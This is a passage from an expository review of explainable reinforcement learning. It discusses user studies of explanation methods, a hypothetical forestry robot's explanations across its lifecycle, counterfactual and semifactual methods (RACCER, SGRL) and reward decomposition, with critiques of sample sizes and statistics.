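After using each method, participants rated it from 1 to 5 for understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability and trust. The new answers to questions received significantly higher ratings on all seven. The new summaries received higher ratings only on completeness (p ≤ 0.04), even though participants had performed better with them and knew their own scores before rating the methods. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the flowcharts because the layout was familiar.

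Their 2022 study of 116 people had produced the same split. Participants who saw charts of the team's tasks answered an average of 1.8 of two questions correctly, compared with 0.9 for animations, but rated the charts higher only on completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggested at the time that people enjoyed the animations. With written answers that took cooperation into account, participants got an average of 5.2 of six questions right, compared with 2.3 for the single-agent version, and rated the cooperative version higher on every measure.

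In both papers, ratings matched performance when people compared two written explanations, but mostly did not when they compared two layouts. This suggests that layout may influence ratings, but whenever the layout changed, the information did too. Showing the same ordering rules once as a flowchart and once as a list would separate the two effects.

The small sample may also explain the summary ratings. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that when 20 people try both conditions, only effects above about d = 0.47 reach significance. Detecting an effect of 0.4 with 80% probability takes 52 people. The study may therefore have missed a moderate preference for the new summaries. The gain in correct answers was large enough to detect, although small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find. The result for completeness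 is weak by itself, since seven independent tests would give at least one false positive about 30% of the time. The same result in the larger 2022 study makes it more credible.

Testing more students would still not show whether the results apply to other people. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that researchers gave no reason for their sample size in 88.2% of them and drew conclusions about people or users in general in 68.2%. They also cite repeated findings that people with a computing background respond differently to explanations. Boggess and colleagues do not justify their sample sizes or report participants' technical backgrounds, and conclude that their approach improves "user performance" without limiting the claim to young adults at a university.

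The intended user is an operator in the field who must decide which tasks are urgent. This operator may know far more about rescues than a student does, but has less time to read a list of rules. Experience can also reduce the value of an explanation. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 38 mostly young participants with gaming experience worked alongside an agent, and explanations did not improve their immediate performance. The researchers suggest that expert users may coordinate well enough to make simple status reports redundant.

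## A forestry robot and the people who need to understand it

A robot's operator and the engineer who trained it may need different explanations of the same action. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) follow one robot from design to daily use and ask who has to understand it at each stage. The robot travels through a forest to a given place, identifies tree species, copes with rough ground and deals with operators and bystanders. It is only an illustration, and they did not build it or test any explanation of its behaviour.

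They distinguish three types of user. The reinforcement learning specialist builds the agent. The domain expert, here a forester, knows the work but not the technology. The end user, here the operator, knows something about forestry but not enough to judge whether a policy is correct. Bekkemoen's six questions sort what such people ask, and the four stages add when they ask it and what they have to decide:

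| Stage | Who needs the explanation | What they decide | Suggested explanations | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Specialist | How to define the states, actions and reward | Decision rules, counterfactuals, answers to queries about the policy | Fidelity |
| Learning | Forester and specialist | Which behaviour to encourage, correct or forbid | Counterfactuals, plain text, saliency maps | Fidelity, relevance, speed |
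| Evaluation | Forester and specialist | Whether to release the robot, train it further or redefine the task | Summaries of the policy, graphs | Fidelity, relevance, cognitive load |
| Deployment | Operator | Where to use the robot and when to step in | Short text, lights, sounds, highlighted images | All four |

The stages form a cycle, since a poor evaluation can send the robot back to learning or development.

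The four measures come from Milani and colleagues. Relevance is how much the explanation helps with the task, which Retzlaff and colleagues would measure by asking users. Speed is the time needed to produce the explanation. They call this "performance", a word they also use for how well the agent does its job. Cognitive load is the mental effort of understanding an explanation, which they would estimate from its length and the overlap between its parts. That estimate is a poor substitute for studying the reader, because a single line of Q-values is short but may mean nothing to a forester.

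Most of the requirements are proposals, and the paper often introduces them with "we propose". It also acknowledges that much work on explainable AI relies on what researchers assume is a good explanation. Later experiments have tested some of the ideas, though none used a forestry robot.

### One detour, four audiences

Retzlaff and colleagues mention replanning a route as one of the robot's challenges but give no numbers. Suppose the planned route runs 60 metres straight across a wet hollow, and the robot turns left and takes a 90-metre path around it. The reward subtracts 1 for each metre and 200 if the robot gets stuck, after which an operator frees it and it continues. The probability of getting stuck is 0.25 in the hollow and 0.01 on the detour. Without discounting, the Q-values are:

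$$Q(\text{straight on}) = -60 - 0.25 \times 200 = -110$$

$$Q(\text{detour}) = -90 - 0.01 \times 200 = -92$$

The detour is therefore better by 18. Suppose also that the robot makes the same detour in an early simulation, in training, in a test and finally in the forest. A real policy would change between these stages, but keeping it fixed shows what depends only on the audience.

### Development: finding faults in the design

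The specialist chooses what the robot can observe, what it can do and what earns a reward. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that a mistake in the reward at this stage could spoil even basic navigation. An explanation for the specialist should therefore connect the detour to the design:

> The detour has a Q-value of −92 and the planned route −110. The probability of getting stuck is 0.01 on the detour and 0.25 on the planned route, and the penalty for getting stuck is 200. With a penalty below 125, the robot would have stayed on the planned route, as the previous version did with a penalty of 100.

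The specialist can now check whether 200 is a sensible penalty. If freeing the robot costs no more than driving an extra 100 metres, the penalty is too high and the detour is a fault.

To measure fidelity, the specialist could remove one input, such as the camera's view of the water, and check whether the Q-values change as much as the explanation implies.

Retzlaff and colleagues want quick, shallow explanations after every change and slow, detailed ones for a few saved versions. For the quick ones, they cite research by Xin and colleagues on how fast feedback helps people develop machine-learning programs. Combining the two kinds is Retzlaff and colleagues' own proposal, as is the requirement that explanations of different versions be comparable. Such comparisons are difficult early in training. They cite a warning by Glanois and colleagues that explanations of a barely trained network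 make no sense, because the network has no coherent behaviour to explain. Two early versions may differ only by chance, and a tidy comparison would hide that. Pre-training, which Retzlaff and colleagues recommend, would reduce the problem by giving the robot some meaningful behaviour from the start.

They are less clear about whether the specialist needs to be able to ask questions. They call development the only stage that does not require interaction, but later complain that a lack of interactivity prevents thorough evaluation at this stage. The second position is more convincing, because a specialist who sees the detour will probably want to try other penalties, and one fixed explanation cannot cover all of them.

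### Learning: explaining before asking for feedback

In the second stage, the forester becomes a teacher, who can score the robot's actions, suggest better ones, demonstrate a task or choose between two examples of behaviour. The forester needs an explanation in familiar terms, and needs it quickly enough to keep the lesson moving:

> The robot went around the hollow because its camera showed standing water, which had often meant soft ground in training. Without the water, it would have gone straight on. Should it cross if there is firm gravel under the water?

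The question gives the forester a chance to supply knowledge that the robot lacks.

The research that Retzlaff and colleagues cite for this stage is mostly about explanations from the teacher to the agent, rather than from the agent to the teacher. For example, Karalus and Lindner found that agents learned faster when teachers who rejected an action also said in which situation it would have been right. The most relevant work they cite on explanations from the agent is by Habibian and colleagues, who found that people preferred questions that revealed what a robot had learned, though this preference does not show that their answers were more useful.

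*Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026) provides software for testing whether explanations help people teach an agent. The software records the agent's behaviour, selects pairs of short clips and can add an explanation to each clip before a person chooses the better one. It has three built-in explanation methods: Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, both forms of feature attribution, and TracInCP, which identifies influential training examples.

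The choices train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how much reward each action deserves. The agent then learns from the predicted rewards. For clips $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, the probability that the person will prefer $\sigma^1$ is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for a state and action. Suppose the model gives a total of 3 to a clip of the robot crossing the hollow and 2 to a clip of the detour. It then predicts that the forester will choose the detour with a probability of about 0.27. If the forester does choose it, training adjusts the rewards to make that choice more likely.

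Chouliaras and colleagues tested the system on three Atari games: Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout. Agents that learned from the reward model did about as well as agents that learned from the game's own score, and sometimes better. In Ms. Pac-Man, performance sometimes dropped sharply after the reward model was updated, possibly because the agent had to adapt to the new rewards.

However, a program, not a person, chose between the clips, always picking the one with the higher game score. Adding explanations made the experiments take longer and left the results unchanged, but because the program's choices depended only on the score, this doesn't show whether explanations would help people. Up to 1,000 simulated users also tested the website that collects preferences, but they followed scripts to measure how it handled heavy traffic. Themis makes Retzlaff and colleagues' proposal easier to test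 but does not yet provide evidence for it. Its built-in methods also fall short of the plain language that Retzlaff and colleagues recommend.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested explanations on human teachers. Their robot arm has to carry a mug upright and close to the table, while keeping away from a laptop and a person. If one of these features varies widely across a teacher's demonstrations, the teacher may not have been paying attention to it. The robot then names the feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

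Twelve people taught the arm in three ways: without guidance, after watching the movement it currently rated best, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The researchers made sure the named feature was always correct. They scored the learned reward by the quality of the movements it selected. The score rose by about 2% of the possible range when people heard which feature was uncertain, and fell by about 2% in each of the other conditions.

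Much of the benefit came from the program giving the new demonstrations more weight for the feature its question concerned. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanations did not significantly reduce the teachers' workload, and only five of the 12 people preferred them. For the forestry robot, this suggests that a question about wet ground may be useful even if it does not make the forester a better teacher, because the program can link the answer to that feature.

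### Evaluation: deciding whether an update is better

Before release, the specialist looks for technical faults and the forester judges whether the robot's behaviour makes sense, both in single decisions and overall. This calls for a global explanation, which covers how often the robot makes such detours and whether the latest training improved matters. An explanation with invented test results might be:

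The robot detoured around deep mud in 96 of 100 tests, up from 60 before the latest feedback. It also detoured around shallow water over firm gravel in 70 of 100 tests, up from 10. Each unnecessary detour added about 30 metres. No test included snow.

The forester can see from this that the feedback made the robot safer in mud but much too cautious around puddles. The final sentence also matters, because winter conditions in the forest could be a reason to delay the release.

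Retzlaff and colleagues require explanations at this stage to work for large policies. They note that people can easily check ten blocks of code describing a policy but will struggle with a hundred. They also cite a review by Wells and Bednarz, in which the developers of several explanation methods named scaling up as a major challenge. So there is some evidence for the problem, but Retzlaff and colleagues only propose a solution, which is to combine a broad summary with graphs of particular decisions.

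They also want explanations to show how the agent's behaviour has changed, and an experiment now supports this. For *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. Participants trained an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. A blue ball added 4 points and a green one 2, while a red ball subtracted 2, lava 3 and each step 0.1.

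In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its actions. The program then offered a new policy, chosen from a set trained in advance because it agreed best with all the corrections so far. The researchers divided participants into four groups:

- One group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and the program adopted every update.
- One group watched the old and new policies on the board where they had given the corrections.
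- One group watched both policies on a random board.
- One group watched both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

Those who saw a comparison could accept or reject the update, and the researchers warned them that it could make the agent worse. The warning was justified, because in the group that received only a notice, just 65% of updates improved the agent's average score across 18 boards.

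People who saw the board with the largest difference were the best at judging whether an update helped in general. People who saw the original board were better at judging its effect on that board. The contrast was sharpest in these two results:

| Correct choices | Original board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the original board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
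| Harmful updates, judged across all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

With the original board, people recognised generally harmful updates less often than they would have by random guessing. A forester who watched only a replay of the muddy hollow could make the same mistake and approve the update without learning that the robot now also avoided harmless puddles.

Choosing better updates also produced better agents. People who saw the largest difference ended up with agents that scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group without comparisons. Solomon and colleagues report no significant advantage over the group that saw the original board. At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing another game themselves or letting the agent play. Those who had seen the largest difference chose the agent most often, but the gap was significant only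 when compared with the random-board group.

Satisfaction followed a different pattern. The groups that saw comparisons were about equally satisfied overall, but people who saw the original board felt more strongly that they could see the effect of their feedback. Solomon and colleagues suggest using both boards, the original to show people what their feedback did and the other to show wider changes.

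The main statistical tests must have counted individual choices rather than people, because the reported values are too large for groups of 62 and 73. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the tests probably overstate the certainty of the results. The participants were also not domain experts, and the small grid is much simpler than a forest.

Using the method on the forestry robot also poses a problem, because to find the board with the largest difference, the program needs a score that correctly measures what people want. If engineers had such a score for the forest, they could compare the two policies without asking the forester. Without one, they could still show the forester places where the policies choose different actions, but the experiment did not test that.

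### Deployment: informing without distracting

The operator may have only a few seconds to decide whether to let the robot continue. Eight words may be enough:

> Possibly soft ground. Going left, 30 metres longer.

Retzlaff and colleagues say that explanations at this stage should be quick, simple and available on demand, and that operators should be able to switch them off. They draw on established rules of interface design and cite Anderson and Bischof, who argue that guidance can help people at first but harm their performance and learning in the long run. They also propose two ideas from cars, a warning light for when the robot is uncertain and a start-up check that everything works, but they don't test either on robot operators.

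*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much a robot should say. In the study, a four-legged robot guide dog led people along a hallway while a language model produced spoken explanations of at most eight words. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks.

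| Content | Time between explanations | Mean satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned path | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and planned path, using more camera images | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the second and third versions was significant. The third version spoke more often and also used more camera images, so its lower rating may not be due to the frequency of speech alone. Sighted participants complained of too much information, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not. The operator of a forestry robot may likewise want fewer messages when walking beside it than when following it in a vehicle without a view of the ground.

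The guide robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist, yet both participants, who were blind or visually impaired, said its definite tone made them feel comfortable. The word "possibly" in the message about soft ground might therefore make an operator less comfortable. But the robot cannot confirm that the ground is soft, so leaving the word out would make the message more reassuring than the evidence allows.

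This complicates the goal of building user trust, which Retzlaff and colleagues make the focus of deployment. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that trust should match what a system can do, since people who trust it too much may follow bad advice and people who trust it too little may ignore good advice. The proposed warning light is a better way to match trust to the robot's abilities than trying to increase trust in general, provided it comes on when the robot is likely to be wrong.

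Hikers who meet the robot also need to know what it will do, but they do not fit any of the three types of user. They have no display and may not be paying attention. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested movement as a signal in two hallway studies of 45 people each. People walked more smoothly when the robot's movement showed which side it would pass on than when it showed its destination. Clear movement also helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this. The forestry robot could begin its left turn early enough for a hiker to notice. The hiker would not learn that the robot is avoiding mud, but probably does not need to.

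### Where the demands conflict

The specialist's explanation of the detour contains two Q-values, two probabilities and three penalties. Reading it aloud would take longer than the operator has to decide, but the short message for the operator is useless for finding a fault in the reward. One solution is for the robot to record the full details for the specialist, speak the short message to the operator and display more information if asked. The robot would have to save the details at the time, because they may be impossible to reconstruct after its policy changes.

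Even with layers of detail, an explanation can leave the operator unaware of a fault. If the penalty of 200 is a mistake, the operator will still hear that the ground may be soft, which is true but does not explain why the robot took an unnecessary detour. Only someone who knows about the penalty can recognise the mistake, so operators need an easy way to report detours that seem wrong, even when the explanation sounds sensible.

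Retzlaff and colleagues also want operators to be able to correct the robot's mistakes after its release, and they cite a system that learns from such corrections. This conflicts with their definition of end users as people who cannot judge whether a policy is correct. An operator in a hurry might send the robot straight across the hollow and get through by luck, which would happen three times out of four. If the robot learned from that correction, it might start crossing deep mud elsewhere. The operator needs to be able to override the robot immediately, but a permanent change to its policy should wait until the forester has compared the old and new behaviour in other parts of the forest.

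## Counterfactual explanations that helped users and similar ones that did not

An operator who sees the forestry robot turn left at the hollow might ask why it did not go straight. A counterfactual explanation is that the robot would have gone straight if there had been no standing water. A *semifactual* explanation is that it would still have avoided the hollow even if the water had been half as deep.

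*Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, develops RACCER to find counterfactuals and SGRL to find semifactuals, and tests both on people. People who saw RACCER's examples predicted an agent's actions significantly better than people who saw counterfactuals from an older method. SGRL's examples brought no significant improvement over a comparison method. These results do not support the conclusion that counterfactuals help people and semifactuals do not.

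### Why a similar-looking state is not enough

For a classifier, a good counterfactual is usually the most similar input that receives a different label. Similarity can be misleading in a task with many steps. In one of Gajcin's examples, a farmer asks why a program predicts a low yield of tomatoes. The program could answer that beans would have yielded more. That changes only one feature, but the farmer chose the crop at the start of the season. A state in which the plants had received more water yesterday is much closer in time. Some similar-looking states, such as a chess position without kings, cannot occur at all.

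A counterfactual explanation can also mislead users by showing an unlikely outcome. Suppose a treatment leads to moderate recovery in 99% of cases and full recovery in 1%. Both outcomes are one action away from the patient's present state, but an explanation that showed the full recovery would give a false impression of the treatment. An explanation is also less useful if it shows a state that the agent's usual actions would not produce. If a farming program never recommends pesticides, a state that only pesticides could produce reveals little about how the program makes decisions.

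### How the two methods search

Both methods therefore search through sequences of actions instead of editing features. In the experiments, the program simulates up to five actions and checks what the agent would do in the resulting states. RACCER keeps states in which the agent takes the action the user asked about, while SGRL keeps states in which the agent still does not take it. SGRL allows the agent to do something new, as long as it avoids that action.

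The programs then rank the remaining states:

| Criterion | RACCER prefers | SGRL prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions needed to reach the state | Few | Few |
| Probability that the agent's policy would choose those actions | High | High |
| Probability that the same actions lead to a state where the agent takes the action in question | High | High |
| Surprising events on the way | Not considered | Many |

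The two methods thus search much the same areas. SGRL favors cases where the agent almost takes the action but doesn't, which makes the "even if" more convincing.

The SGRL formula for surprising events seems to do the opposite of what Gajcin intends. It averages the probabilities of the events along the path, and the search favours likely events because it maximises this average. In the user study's environment, the average score was 0.01 or less, so this criterion probably had little influence there.

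RACCER has three versions. RACCER-HTS builds a tree of possible futures and returns the single best state. RACCER-Advance also looks forward, but starts with a population of action sequences and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones, which produces several different examples. RACCER-Rewind does the same from a point five actions in the past, to show what could have happened if the agent had acted differently or had different luck. SGRL has an Advance and a Rewind version. As *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes, RACCER needs access to the agent's environment, so someone with only recordings of the agent cannot use it.

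### One tree, two explanations

Gajcin's main test environment is a five-by-five grid in which an agent has to shoot a dragon. The agent can shoot only along a clear row or column, and it can chop down an adjacent tree or wall. It loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for shooting the dragon. At each step, a new tree or wall may appear on certain squares, each with a probability of 25%.

Suppose a tree on one of these squares stands between the agent and the dragon. The agent chops, and a user asks why it did not shoot. A single chop has three possible results:

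| Result of chopping | Probability | Agent's next action | Use as an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square is clear | 0.50 | Shoot | Counterfactual |
| A wall replaces the tree | 0.25 | Chop | Semifactual |
| A new tree replaces the old one | 0.25 | Chop | None, since nothing has changed |

The user learns from the counterfactual that the agent would have shot if the tree had not been there, and from the semifactual that it would not have shot even if the obstacle had been a wall. The semifactual rules out the type of obstacle as a reason but does not show what would make the agent shoot.

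RACCER-HTS compares possible counterfactuals by a score, where lower is better:

$$L = \frac{n}{5} + (1-F) + (1-C)$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions, $F$ is the average probability of those actions under the agent's policy, and $C$ is the probability that they lead to a state where the agent takes the action in question. Suppose the policy gives chopping a probability of 0.9. The cleared square then scores $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8$. The agent could also walk three squares to a place where a clear shot is certain. If the policy gives those moves an average probability of 0.1, the walk scores $0.6 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.5$, so RACCER shows the cleared square, which has the lower score. Without the policy term, the walk would have the lower score, 0.6 compared with 0.7, even though this agent rarely takes that route.

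The agent in this grid learned Q-values, which Gajcin converts into probabilities with the softmax formula, giving actions with higher values higher probabilities. Doubling every reward would leave the best policy unchanged but would change these probabilities, and could therefore change which example RACCER picks.

### Five environments

Gajcin compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a method by Huber and colleagues that trains a neural network to turn a state into one where the agent would act differently. The network learns from recorded states and does not check whether any actions lead to the new state. RACCER's examples were always realistic because RACCER had reached them in simulation.

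| Environment | Agent's task | Source of chance | GANterfactual-RL: realistic examples | GANterfactual-RL: questions answered | RACCER-Advance: questions answered | RACCER-Advance: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | Cross a grid and exit | Ice | 100% | 69% | 81% | 3 s |
| Dragon grid | Shoot the dragon | New trees and walls | 32% | 18% | 80% | 6 s |
| Highway | Drive fast without crashing | Other vehicles | 100% | 66% | 100% | 497 s |
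| Farm | Grow and harvest tomatoes | Weather | 50% | 26% | 32% | 99 s |
| CitiBikes | Move bikes between five stations | Demand | 39% | 100% | 100% | 130 s |

In the two small grids, Gajcin could find a path of actions to fewer than 5% of GANterfactual-RL's examples. RACCER naturally scores better on this measure because it works by reaching states through actions. The realism figures are more informative, because RACCER does not use realism to rank its examples and an impossible picture could mislead anyone.

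In CitiBikes, a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, RACCER's examples were reachable but very unlikely to occur. The agent has 250 possible actions there, compared with at most seven in the other environments. RACCER answered every question, but each example was the maximum of five actions away, and the probability that those actions would lead to the desired choice rounded to 0.

For semifactuals, SGRL was compared with S-GEN, a method Kenny and Huang designed for classifiers. SGRL's examples were realistic in all five environments. S-GEN's were always realistic in three, but in the farm environment only about 40% were realistic when it had to produce several per question. In CitiBikes, however, S-GEN answered every question, while SGRL-Advance answered 93% and SGRL-Rewind 64%.

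### The two user studies

Both studies used the dragon grid and recruited members of the public online. Participants first saw some of the agent's decisions with explanations, then predicted its actions in new situations without any.

| | RACCER study | SGRL study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, of whom 121 passed attention checks | 90 |
| Groups | RACCER-HTS (63), GANterfactual-RL (58) | SGRL-Advance, SGRL-Rewind, S-GEN |
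| Agents to learn about | Two | One |
| Decisions shown | 10 per agent | 9 |
| Predictions per person | 20 | 10 |
| Correct with the new method | 76.2% | 77.6% (Advance), 75.0% (Rewind) |
| Correct with the comparison method | 70.9% | 68.6% |
| Significant difference | Yes (p = 0.0185) | No |

RACCER's advantage of about five percentage points is roughly one more correct prediction out of 20. SGRL-Advance had a larger advantage, about nine points, but it was not significant, most likely because the study was small. By a rough calculation, the SGRL study, with about 30 people per group, had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations, while the RACCER study had the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Each person in the SGRL study also answered half as many questions, which makes individual scores less precise. The result is therefore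 weak evidence that semifactuals do not help.

Participants in the RACCER study also had to choose which of the two agents would keep costs low and which would finish quickly. One agent had learned with equal penalties for chopping trees and walls, and the other with a penalty five times as high for walls. People who had seen RACCER's examples chose correctly 53.2% of the time, and the other group 58.6%. Guessing would give 50%.

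Gajcin suggests that counterfactuals explain single decisions and so reveal little about an agent's general preferences. This fits Rachum and colleagues' argument that a recurring pattern is a separate thing to explain. An agent's dislike of walls appears only across many situations, for example as a lower probability of chopping walls than trees. A participant who sees when the agent would chop or shoot may never see it choose between a tree and a wall.

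### What the ratings add

After the predictions, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. They rated RACCER's significantly more useful (p = 0.0057), complete (p = 0.0095) and detailed (p = 0.0190) than GANterfactual-RL's. Ratings for trustworthiness, reliability and actionability did not differ significantly. A standard correction for seven comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.007, and only the difference in usefulness remains significant.

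People rated RACCER's explanations as more useful for understanding the agent, and they also made better predictions with them. But they did little better than chance when they had to decide which agent to use, which a company relying on the ratings would have missed.

According to the thesis's abstract, users rated SGRL's explanations highly. The detailed results show only that average ratings for all three methods were above 2.5, with no significant differences between them. The midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale is 3, so an average above 2.5 could be slightly unfavourable.

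### What the designs cannot separate

Neither study included a group without explanations. Participants knew the rules of the game and saw what the agent did in the training situations, so they could have predicted many actions without explanations. *RACCER* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, concludes that it helps users predict an agent's behaviour better. The evidence supports this only in comparison with GANterfactual-RL, whose counterfactuals might not have helped users or might even have hindered them.

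A counterfactual is also an extra example of the agent's behaviour. Someone who sees ten decisions with two counterfactuals each learns what the agent does in 30 situations instead of ten. Twenty additional ordinary situations might have taught them just as much. A semifactual contains less of this information, because it rules out only one of the agent's six actions.

It is also unclear why RACCER's examples worked better than GANterfactual-RL's. Gajcin links poorer user performance to unrealistic examples, but chose the study's situations so that participants would see only realistic examples. Participants saw the original and counterfactual states but not the actions connecting them, so they could not tell directly whether a counterfactual state was reachable. RACCER's examples may have differed from the original state in ways that were easier to notice. Researchers could find out by removing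 one criterion at a time from RACCER's search and testing each version on people.

The study tested only RACCER-HTS, which took 44 seconds per example in the dragon grid and up to an hour in the farm and highway environments. The faster versions have no user results. No result shows whether people learn more from explanations about a changed past than from those about a possible future, although psychologists have found that people reason about the two differently.

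Two details of the SGRL study may have hidden a benefit. SGRL found three or more semifactuals for a typical question, but the study showed one at random instead of the most informative. The instructions also told participants that chopping a wall carried an extremely large penalty, but according to the thesis, the agent in the SGRL tests received the same penalty for trees and walls. Anyone who believed the instructions would have expected the agent to avoid walls. This mismatch affected all three groups, so it cannot explain the differences between them, but it could have made everyone's predictions less accurate.

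The two studies cannot be compared with each other either. The SGRL-Advance group predicted slightly more accurately than the RACCER group, but they learned about one agent instead of two and received a different introduction. To compare the two types of explanation, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see one or the other for the same agent.

### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers, who want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, propose several tests and set out their weaknesses:

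| Test | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the agent will do next | They may guess correctly, and one action reveals little about a long task |
| Goal | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Researchers must train several agents with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Predict what the agent is trying to do over the next few actions | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
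| Counterfactual | Find a change that would alter the agent's action | A counterfactual explanation may contain the answer |
| Joint task | Work with the agent and try to score well | They may succeed without an explanation |

They also suggest timing the answers, although response times vary widely for other reasons. They recommend including a group that gets no explanations and keeping the ratings as a second measure. Researchers can then check whether people's confidence matches their performance, since someone who is confidently wrong may be worse off than someone who received no explanation. The paper illustrates these proposals with an invented game and includes no experiment.

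Gajcin's prediction task is a next-action test, and its use of new situations prevented the explanations from giving away the answers. The choice between agents is close to a goal test and is the only part of either study that required a practical decision. Dorsch and Moll found that research from 2017 to 2025 also rarely measured whether explanations improved people's decisions.

A person can predict an agent's actions correctly and still miss a fault in it. Suppose an engineer mistakenly rewarded chopping so generously that the agent kept cutting down new trees and ignored the dragon. A participant could learn to predict "chop" every time and still think the agent was clearing a path. A test for developers should therefore include agents with known faults and have participants identify what is wrong with them. Gajcin describes a similar earlier study by Olson and colleagues that used counterfactuals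 to help people recognise agents that relied on artificial pixels instead of the game itself.

### Learning from an agent's mistakes

Showing people something an agent would not do can also help them predict its behavior. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrowed this idea from mathematics lessons, where pupils who explain and correct a wrong answer tend to remember the material better. Participants learned how two simulated robots behaved in small grids. One was a taxi that delivered packages and received a penalty for driving through mud. The other had to reach a destination and received smaller penalties for moving when it used a skateboard.

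Everyone watched the same demonstrations and received feedback on the same practice problems. One group predicted the robot's path, a second group also explained their predictions, and a third group saw a wrong path, explained the error and corrected it. Narayan based the wrong paths on common mistakes seen in earlier research, such as cutting through mud when going around it would bring a smaller penalty.

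The design has three features that would improve tests of counterfactuals:

- Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other objects, so people could not rely on what they already knew about taxis.
- A second test 24 to 36 hours later measured what they remembered.
- Besides marking each path right or wrong, Narayan calculated *regret*, the reward lost by taking the participant's path instead of the best one.

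Regret distinguishes a small error from a serious misunderstanding. If mud carries a penalty of 3 and avoiding it takes two extra moves with a penalty of 1 each, a path through one muddy square has a regret of 1. A path through five such squares has a regret of 5, but both paths count as wrong on the other measure.

The results supported none of the six hypotheses. The type of practice made no significant difference to correct paths (p = 0.528) or regret (p = 0.695) in the first test, or to the change in either measure between the first test and the second (p = 0.590 and 0.234). It also had no significant effect on how much people felt they had learned or how hard they found the task. The abstract still suggests that explaining and correcting errors improves memory, based on average scores that rose in the two groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that only predicted.

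Those averages are not reliable evidence. Only 39 people took the first test, and 30 returned for the second. The group that explained its predictions shrank from 13 to 8, and the people who came back may have been more motivated. Narayan acknowledges that the study was too small and estimates that future ones need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

Unlike ratings, the written explanations can show researchers which misunderstanding led to a wrong prediction. Most participants who wrote them reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, and they generally performed better than those who copied the demonstrations or restated the goal. This does not prove that teaching people to think about costs would help, because participants who already understood the robot may have been better able to explain it.

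### A fairer test of RACCER and SGRL

A fairer test would show everyone the same decisions by the same agent and randomly assign people to four groups. The first group would see only those decisions. The second would also see extra ordinary situations, the third the same number of counterfactuals, and the fourth the same number of semifactuals. Comparing the last two groups with the second would show whether carefully chosen examples teach people more than ordinary ones.

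Everyone would then predict actions, look for a planted fault and choose between agents, with a second round a day or more later. Each group would need about 100 people, several times as many as in the SGRL study, to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. A version for foresters would need to recruit them as participants, and set a realistic time limit if they have to decide while the robot is moving.

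## Explaining a choice by the rewards behind it

In Gajcin's study of counterfactuals, participants learned to predict two agents' actions but could barely tell which agent would keep costs low. A counterfactual shows when an agent would act differently, but not what it stands to gain or lose. An explanation based on rewards shows those gains and losses directly. The forestry robot's detour, for example, has a Q-value 18 points higher than the route through the hollow. It loses 30 points for the extra distance and gains 48 because the robot is less likely to get stuck.

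### What the agent has to learn

The robot can give those two figures only if its training kept them separate. An ordinary agent receives one reward at each step and learns one Q-value for each action, so the detour's value of −92 doesn't show how much of it comes from distance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) mentions an agent for the computer game Dota 2 that received only the sum of more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and wealth, as its reward.

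Reward decomposition instead gives the agent a separate number for each reward type in a set $C$. The agent adds up its Q-values for the types and takes the action with the highest total:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent chooses its action by the total of the separate values, so those values are part of its own calculation. Besides Q-values and a reward with meaningful parts, this requires a learning framework that estimates all the separate values for the same future, the one that follows from the agent's overall policy. The agent must also have tried the actions it now rejects, or its values for them will be poor and so will any comparison.

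### Finding the reward that decided the choice

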